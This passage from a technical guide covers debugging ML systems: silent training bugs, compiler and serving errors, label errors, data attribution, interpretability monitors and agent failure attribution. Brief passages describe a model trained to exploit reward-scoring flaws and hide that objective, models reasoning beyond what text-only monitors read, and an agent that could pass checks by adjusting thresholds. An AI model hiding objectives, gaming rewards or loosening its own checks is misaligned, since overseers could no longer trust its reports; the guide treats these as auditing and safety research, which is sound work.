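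2. TrainCheck fills in templates such as "A and B have the same value" or "A always happens before B" to produce candidate rules.
3. For each candidate, it collects the cases in which the rule holds and those in which it fails.
4. It searches for a condition that is true in all the cases where the rule holds and false in all the others. If there is none, it drops the rule.
5. During the real training run, it checks the rule whenever the condition is met.

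To detect the BLOOM bug, TrainCheck had to search for the conditions under which a rule holds. Most weights on different processors differ, because the processors hold different parts of the split layers. The rule that two sets of weights are equal held only once for every 38 times it failed, so a tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck needed a recording from only two processors to find that the rule always held when the weights belonged to an unsplit layer and were on different processors.

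When the researchers reran the faulty code, clipping first took effect at the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch at the third. The tool can detect a difference as small as 0.00000001 in a single weight. Because only the copied layers met the rule's condition, the report also pointed to the code that handled them.

TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors that the researchers reproduced, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Monitors of loss and similar signals caught two. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and pointed close to it in the other eight. Real errors provide stronger evidence than injected bugs, and 14 of the 20 were not among the 88 that had guided the tool's design. But the researchers chose errors they could reproduce, so the result doesn't show that TrainCheck would catch 90 per cent of all silent errors.

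It missed an error in calculating the number of training steps, which ended training too early, and a bug in the code that saves the model. It didn't record the variables involved in either case.

On programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate was below 2 per cent when its rules came from five or six similar programs. Rules drawn from fewer programs produce more false positives. In one case, with rules from a single tutorial, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine. Many of the others were reports that the program never called a function that its model didn't use. An engineer has to recognise these reports as false, but can then dismiss them as a group.

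The rules also cover only behaviour that appears in the examples. TrainCheck can't reliably detect a bug in a type of layer that appears in just one of 15 tutorials. And if every example uses the same faulty library, the faulty behaviour may become a rule.

### Comparison with a trusted reference

A newly released model may have no working examples to learn from, but there is often a slower, simpler program that performs the same calculation. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on many processors with the same training on one.

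The results never match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training on many processors changes the order of additions, so even a correct program's results differ slightly from the reference.

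TTrace estimates how much difference to expect by running the reference program twice, the second time with inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error. It then runs the reference and the program under test for one step with the same weights and data, and reports any intermediate result that differs by more than expected. To find the source, it gives each component the same inputs in both programs, so an error in an early layer doesn't spread to later ones.

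In one known bug, the layer that turns words into numbers looked up the wrong entries when its table was split across processors. The loss curves of the faulty and correct programs took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3 per cent apart. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from the widely used Megatron-LM framework and related software, and it found three new ones.

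### Plumbline's gradient test

Amazon uses a broader system, Plumbline, to check newly released models before its teams train them further. It checks data preparation, the loading and saving of weights, and the exported model, as well as the training step. It compares them against references including the model's official files and a separate implementation that runs at high precision on an ordinary processor.

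For each component of the network, Plumbline compares the gradients g from the program under test with the gradients g_ref from the reference:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If the reference gives the gradients 3 and 4 and the program gives 3 and 4.5, then s = 0.5/5 = 0.1.

The component fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

F₁ is the value of s between two runs of the standard training setup, so it measures how much results normally vary. F₂ is the value of s between the reference at low precision and at high precision, so it measures the effect of rounding. If F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.01, the limit is 0.04, and the component with s = 0.1 fails.

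This test can catch errors that don't show up in the loss. When engineers split DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight processors, some attention weights received eight times their proper gradient because the program summed the processors' contributions and then summed the totals again. For those weights alone, s is 7. The test pools all the weights in a component, so the measured s is lower if most of the others are correct.

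Wen and colleagues chose the factor of 4 to keep noise from causing failures. In runs without a known defect, s stayed at or below 3.44 times the larger noise level. In steps that had a known defect and failed, it was at least 4.35 times that level. The 4.35 figure offers limited reassurance because it excludes any defect too small to fail the test.

### What Plumbline found

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in five models and three frameworks, 32 of them silent. The checks that compare individual parts with a reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. Training runs on real workloads mainly exposed crashes, hangs and slowdowns. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed as stable.

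Three examples show how different the silent problems were:

- GLM-5.3-Flash was not trained to stop, because the program left the token that ends a reply out of the text it learned from.
- The program that loaded gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of 32 matrices. They were square, so their shape gave nothing away. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training and the run passed.
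- In another test, 92 per cent of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. The program stored them in a format in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so an adjustment of 0.000005 rounds to nothing.

A coding agent runs Plumbline. The agent chooses which checks to run, searches for causes and proposes fixes, but the rules for passing stay the same within each version of the system. A human reviewer approves the agent's plan and any critical change. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and the reviewer then confirms it. Setting the rules in advance is sensible, because an agent that could adjust a threshold could pass a check without solving the problem.

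Developers had fixed 42 of the problems or reported them to the software's maintainers, which is evidence that they were real. Wen and colleagues were the first to raise eight of these. But they work at Amazon and evaluated their own system, and there is no count of the problems it missed. The system also can't check a component without a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, had no suitable implementation for the gradient test.

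The BLOOM bug shows how the four kinds of tool differ.

| Kind of tool | What it needs | Result on the BLOOM bug |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over symptoms | A training run | Monitors of the loss missed it |
| Checks before training | A model and one batch | Out of reach |
| Inferred invariants | Working example programs | Found one step after it took effect |
| Comparison with a reference | A trusted program for the same calculation | Not tested, but TTrace found a similar bug |

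### Errors from compilers and serving software

A correctly trained model can still give wrong answers if other software changes its calculations. A compiler, for example, translates the model's code into a faster version that should give the same outputs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from one year (19 per cent) concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs without warning.

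They examined 116 such bugs in detail. In one, a program was supposed to return the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it ran. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler reused an old translation without checking that the position in the list had changed. A test that ran the compiled program only once would have missed the bug. The most common type, with 25 cases, involved two variables that share memory. If a program brightens part of an X-ray, the full image should change too, but the compiled version may change one without the other.

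Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8 per cent of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers then had a language model modify existing tests to include patterns that had triggered past bugs. The modified tests exposed 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Knowing where real bugs occur therefore helps testers find more, although the study doesn't show how many remain.

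Serving software, which runs a finished model for many users at once, causes similar problems. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a bug in the popular serving program vLLM that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30 per cent. In one example, the model calculated the cost of a food order as $100 in vLLM and $29 in the reference software. Some layers of Gemma 3 should use only the most recent part of a text, but vLLM applied this limit to every layer. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

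Their tool, Ekka, has a language model match the components of the serving program with those of the reference, even where one program combines several steps into one. It then calculates an error ratio for each component:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the output of the serving program, X_R is the reference output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference output at full precision. The small number ε prevents division by zero. A correct component has a ratio near 1, because its error is about as large as the reference's rounding error. Ekka looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays above 1.5. In the researchers' measurements, 99 per cent of correct components had ratios below 1.41, while faulty ones had ratios from 3.13 to over 1,000.

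On 17 real bugs, Ekka identified the faulty component in 80 per cent of single attempts, at an average cost of about $30. Each attempt could list three possible components, so an engineer might still have to check all three. The benchmark excluded bugs that were hard to reproduce, and Ekka is not suited to faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests. Ekka also helped to diagnose four open bugs, and the programs' developers confirmed all four diagnoses.

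These cases matter to any organisation that buys a model and runs it on different software from the developer's. A hospital could run a fixed set of a few hundred test cases on both its own installation and the developer's reference version, then compare the answers. It should repeat this after every update to the compiler or serving software, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### What correct code leaves unproved

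Fixing everything these tools report gives engineers good evidence that the program performs the calculation its developers intended, at least in the settings they checked. But the developers may have intended the wrong calculation. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues would still have rated patients with asthma as low-risk if its code had been perfect, because the hospital records contained that pattern. A reference program trained on the same records would have learned the same pattern, so comparing the two would have shown no difference. A model trained with correct code will also learn from mislabelled cases and misleading cues.

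The size of a numerical error does not show how many decisions it affects. Suppose a triage system marks patients as urgent if their risk is at least 50 per cent, and a bug lowers every risk by two percentage points. A patient whose score should be 90 per cent is still marked urgent, but one whose score should be 51 per cent gets 49 and is not. The number of wrong decisions depends on how many patients are just above the threshold, which gradients and loss curves do not show.

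Fixing a training bug can also change a model's decisions. The retrained model has new weights and may fail on patients whom the faulty version got right, so it needs testing again even if its average accuracy has improved.

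## Tracing a wrong decision to data, model or agent step

If the code is correct and a decision is still wrong, the cause may be the training data or what the model learned from it. In an agent, it may also be a single action, such as opening the wrong patient's file. Engineers need to know which, because correcting labels won't fix an agent that opens the wrong file.

### Wrong labels in the training data

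Confident learning, a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021), looks for labels that are probably wrong. It compares each label with the prediction of a model that never saw it:

1. Engineers split the scans into five parts and train five models, each on four parts. Each model then predicts the labels of the part it didn't see, so it can't simply have memorised a wrong label.
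2. For each class, they average the probability that the models gave it over all scans with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. They flag a scan if the probability of a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold.

In symbols, the threshold for class j is

t_j = (1/n_j) × Σ p_j(x)

where the sum covers the n_j scans labelled j, and p_j(x) is the predicted probability that scan x belongs to class j.

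Suppose the model gives scans labelled malignant an average malignant probability of 0.85. If a scan labelled benign has a malignant probability of 0.97, the method flags the label because 0.97 is above that average. It doesn't flag a benign label on a scan with a malignant probability of 0.80, although the model also predicts malignant there, because 0.80 is below the average. If the model gave lower probabilities to scans labelled malignant, with an average of only 0.60, the method would flag this label too.

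The method also estimates how many labels are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 scans labelled benign pass the benign threshold, 36 pass the malignant one and 64 pass neither, the estimated share of wrong labels is 36/936, or about 38 of the 1,000 scans.

A flag is only a reason to recheck the label, because the model may be the one that is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Human reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, and the researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of labels across the test sets were wrong. A hospital would save a lot of work by having a radiologist recheck only the flagged scans, but it shouldn't let the software change the labels.

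Confident learning works best on scattered labelling mistakes. If a clinic labelled every small tumour benign, the models would learn to do the same, and their predictions would agree with the wrong labels. Confident learning also can't find a misleading pattern in correct records, such as the low death rate of pneumonia patients with asthma.

### Which training examples influenced an output

Data attribution starts from a wrong output and estimates how it would change if a given training example were missing. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and retrain, but with 100,000 examples this would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) brought to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the change without retraining:

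change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of training examples and g is the gradient of the removed example's loss, which measures how much that loss changes as the weights change. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights.

A simple example is a model with one weight, the predicted length of a hospital stay. Training sets that weight to the average of five past stays of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 11 days, so the model predicts 5 days. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the 11-day stay is 5 − 11 = −6. The formula gives an estimated change in the prediction of −6/5, or −1.2 days, if this stay is removed. Retraining on the other four gives an average of 3.5, so the true change is −1.5 days. The estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size, and it gets closer as the number of examples grows.

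Estimating these changes is harder for neural networks because their loss has many minima, and retraining may lead to a different one. In a small image network, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) reports that the estimates are much less dependable in deeper networks.

Researchers now usually test attribution methods by removing many random groups of training examples, retraining each time, and comparing the actual outputs with the predicted ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that earlier methods' predictions often correlate only weakly with the retrained models' outputs. Their own method's predictions are close to the best possible, but it has to work backwards through the whole training run for each output it explains. A hospital could use this method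 for a few serious errors if it has the training data and a record of the run, which a buyer of a finished model normally lacks.

Engineers should treat the ranking from methods that need less compute as a list of possible causes. They can remove the top 50 examples, retrain, and see whether the decision changes. They should also retrain after removing 50 random examples, because retraining alone can change a borderline decision.

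### Groups of cases with high error

A single error may be part of an unnoticed pattern. IBM Research's *Managing the risk in AI* describes FreaAI, a tool that finds groups of cases in which a model is unusually inaccurate and describes them in terms a person can understand. In IBM's example, a bank finds that its loan model makes too many errors for people aged 45 to 60 on the US East Coast. For text or images, the tool can use separate facts about each item. For example, a model that rates film reviews might do badly on reviews of films that are over 15 years old and longer than 1.75 hours.

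The search can flag groups whose high error rates are due to chance. Suppose a loan model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the tool finds a group of 40 people with six errors, three times the usual rate. If the group's true error rate is 5 per cent, the chance of six or more errors is about 1.4 per cent. But if the tool examines 500 separate groups of 40, about seven will have six or more errors by chance. The bank should therefore check each suspicious group on new cases before acting on it. IBM's account includes no measurements of how often the groups FreaAI finds still have high error rates on new cases.

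Scans may come without useful facts such as age or region. Domino, a later method by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), uses a network trained on images and text to place similar images close together, then looks for clusters with many errors. It also suggests a description of each cluster in words. In tests on 1,235 known groups on which models performed poorly, Domino found 36 per cent, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds of them, a search that finds no such group doesn't show that none exists.

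### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cue

Engineers who know where a model fails still need to know why. An explanation tool might show that a bone scanner's model uses a hospital's text tag instead of the bone. This is easy to confirm if someone already suspects the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, where the user doesn't know what to look for.

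In one study, researchers planted false cues in training images, such as a tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: maps of the influential parts of an image, scores for named concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. None was effective at revealing a cue the user didn't already know about. Blur was especially hard to detect, plausibly because a map can highlight a tag but has no single place to highlight for a blur. The maps also sometimes pointed to a false cue in models that didn't use it, which could lead an engineer to spend weeks trying to fix a nonexistent fault.

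In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues gave people such maps and asked them to identify defective models. The participants could not do this from the maps and relied mainly on whether the model's predictions were right. Explanations are therefore more useful for testing a suspicion than for raising one. An engineer who suspects blur can test this more directly by blurring some images and measuring how the predictions change.

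Newer results are better when investigators can combine several tools. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training. Four teams looked for anything wrong with the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three found the hidden objective, using the training data, the model's behaviour and tools that read its internal activity. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, but the result suggests that access to the data and the model's internals helps.

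### Tools that read a network's internal activity

Researchers have tried to break a network's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer, into parts with a clear meaning and to explain how those parts produce an answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully explain networks towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

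One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only the written text may miss more. Investigating unwanted behaviour also often requires knowing what a model was processing when it acted. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses such tools to help monitor deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence, so a hospital should use one only alongside independent checks, such as a dose calculator.

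Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how well a simple internal monitor detects failed runs of customer service agents on tau-bench. The monitor learns the average activations in successful runs, and the usual spread around them. It then scores each step of a new run by its distance from that average:

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

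Here h is the list of d activations just before the agent acts, μ is the average and σ is the spread. The run's score is the score of its most unusual step, and calculating it requires no examples of failure.

Over 660 runs, the internal monitor reached an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps in each run reached 0.716, because failing runs tend to be longer. A language model used as a judge scored 0.433, no better than chance. On failures without any tool error, which are the hardest to notice, the internal monitor fell to 0.624. As with monitors for unfamiliar X-rays, most alarms are false when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace their review.

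### Naming the step where an agent's run failed

When an agent's run fails, the developer still has to find out what to repair. In a system of several agents, one may plan, another search the web and a third write the answer, so a wrong answer in step 40 may come from a misread web page in step 6. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

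Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them. The researchers then asked language models to find the errors by reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. At best, the models identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the exact step 14.2 per cent of the time.

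Two studies from October 2026 report much better results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts at the visible failure and traces back which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves up to four candidates, and a language model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead gave newer models a plain prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

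| Method | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Agent, algorithm-built | Step, algorithm-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |

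Even in the best of these results, the named step is wrong in nearly half of the algorithm-built runs and about 60 per cent of the hand-designed ones, which have longer records. The ranking is uncertain because the plain-prompt percentages are consistent with test sets of 28 hand-designed and 63 algorithm-built runs, about half the benchmark. At that size, one hand-designed run changes a score by 3.6 points. A developer can start by looking at the named agent, but should check the named step before changing anything.

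Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. With Qwen 7B, a classifier found the exact step in 47.6 per cent of the algorithm-built runs, while the model itself, when prompted, found it in at most 14.3 per cent. They conclude that the model contains information about the failure that doesn't appear in its answers. This is only partly convincing, because the classifier learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark and the prompted model did not.

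Incomplete records explain some of the errors in tracing failures. Who&When shows what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this prevents developers from reliably finding the cause in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases. On their own benchmark of 220 failures, a language model that could search the full records found the right step in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent when it had only the agents' outputs. Letting it rerun the system to test possible causes raised this to 33 per cent. Keeping complete logs is therefore a relatively easy way to make an agent's failures easier to trace.

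### Labels that can mislead

Benchmarks for failure attribution sometimes differ in which step they count as the decisive error. Suppose one agent invents a fact in step 5 and a fact-checking agent misses it in step 7. Under the definition used by Zhang and colleagues, the decisive error is in step 5. Chen and colleagues would choose step 7, because the system could still have recovered until then. Both answers are useful, but they lead to different repairs.

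Some labels are also easy to guess. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their data. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and by convention the label marks the point where it did. Replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, naming the last step was hardly better than chance.

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. It contains 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026). But inserted errors can leave signs that give them away, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found in this benchmark. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural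 ones, which are the errors developers need to find.

### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a model's diagnosis of a failed run without using labels. The model reads the run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. Software restores the system to its state just before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues from there. This happens five times. For comparison, the agent also continues five times from its own original action, because it might succeed on a second try without the change. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

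In one run of 44 steps, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email in step 43. Seven of the 13 models proposed an email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of a refund in step 42. All five continuations then failed, while three of five succeeded with the original refund, so this diagnosis lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points.

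Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Agreement with the other models was a poor guide to success. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the others favoured, but came eighth in repairs.

Explaining a failure afterwards can also be easier than preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it was given the whole run and was told that the run had failed, but 30.6 when it monitored the same runs as they unfolded and could replace one action before it took effect. Three other models showed no clear difference. The tasks come from a simulated online shop that software can restore exactly. A hospital can't take back a message a patient has already read, so it would have to replay failures in a copy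 of its systems.

### Repairing the fault

Pan and colleagues count retraining and policy changes as repairs. A policy change is usually the quickest. If a loan model does badly on one group, IBM Research suggests that the bank stop making automatic decisions for that group or train a separate model for it. Stopping automatic decisions takes effect at once and is easy to check, but it leaves the faulty model in place and gives the bank's staff more work.

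Retraining on corrected data addresses the cause but can also make previously correct decisions wrong. Model editing changes only selected weights, for example to replace an outdated fact in a language model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a common method for locating where a model stores a fact didn't show which layer was best to edit. Engineers also need to check related facts after an edit, because a model that has learned the name of a hospital's new director may still give the old director's phone number.

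For all three kinds of repair, engineers can test the old and new systems on the same cases and count the changes in both directions. Suppose a retrained scan model gives these results on 10,000 scans:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,430 | 70 |
| Old model wrong | 120 | 380 |

Accuracy rises from 95 to 95.5 per cent, but the new model gives a wrong result for 70 patients whom the old model classified correctly. If many of the 70 are young women with dense breast tissue, the repair has moved the problem to another group. Engineers should also retrain the model on the old data with different random numbers. If this also produces about 70 new errors, the errors seen after the repair probably come from chance variation between training runs, not from the corrected labels.

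Testing a repair requires three sets of cases. The first contains the original failure and others like it that the engineers didn't use for the repair, since a model may just memorise the case that revealed the fault. The second contains cases that the old system got right, with enough from each important group. If 3,000 such cases all stay right, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the repair breaks fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of this kind. The third contains new cases from a silent trial, because repeated repairs can fit a system to a fixed test set.

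Changes to an agent should also be tested over repeated runs. If the agent already succeeds at a task in 40 per cent of attempts, a change that has no effect has a 40 per cent chance of passing a single test, but only about a 1 per cent chance of passing five in a row.
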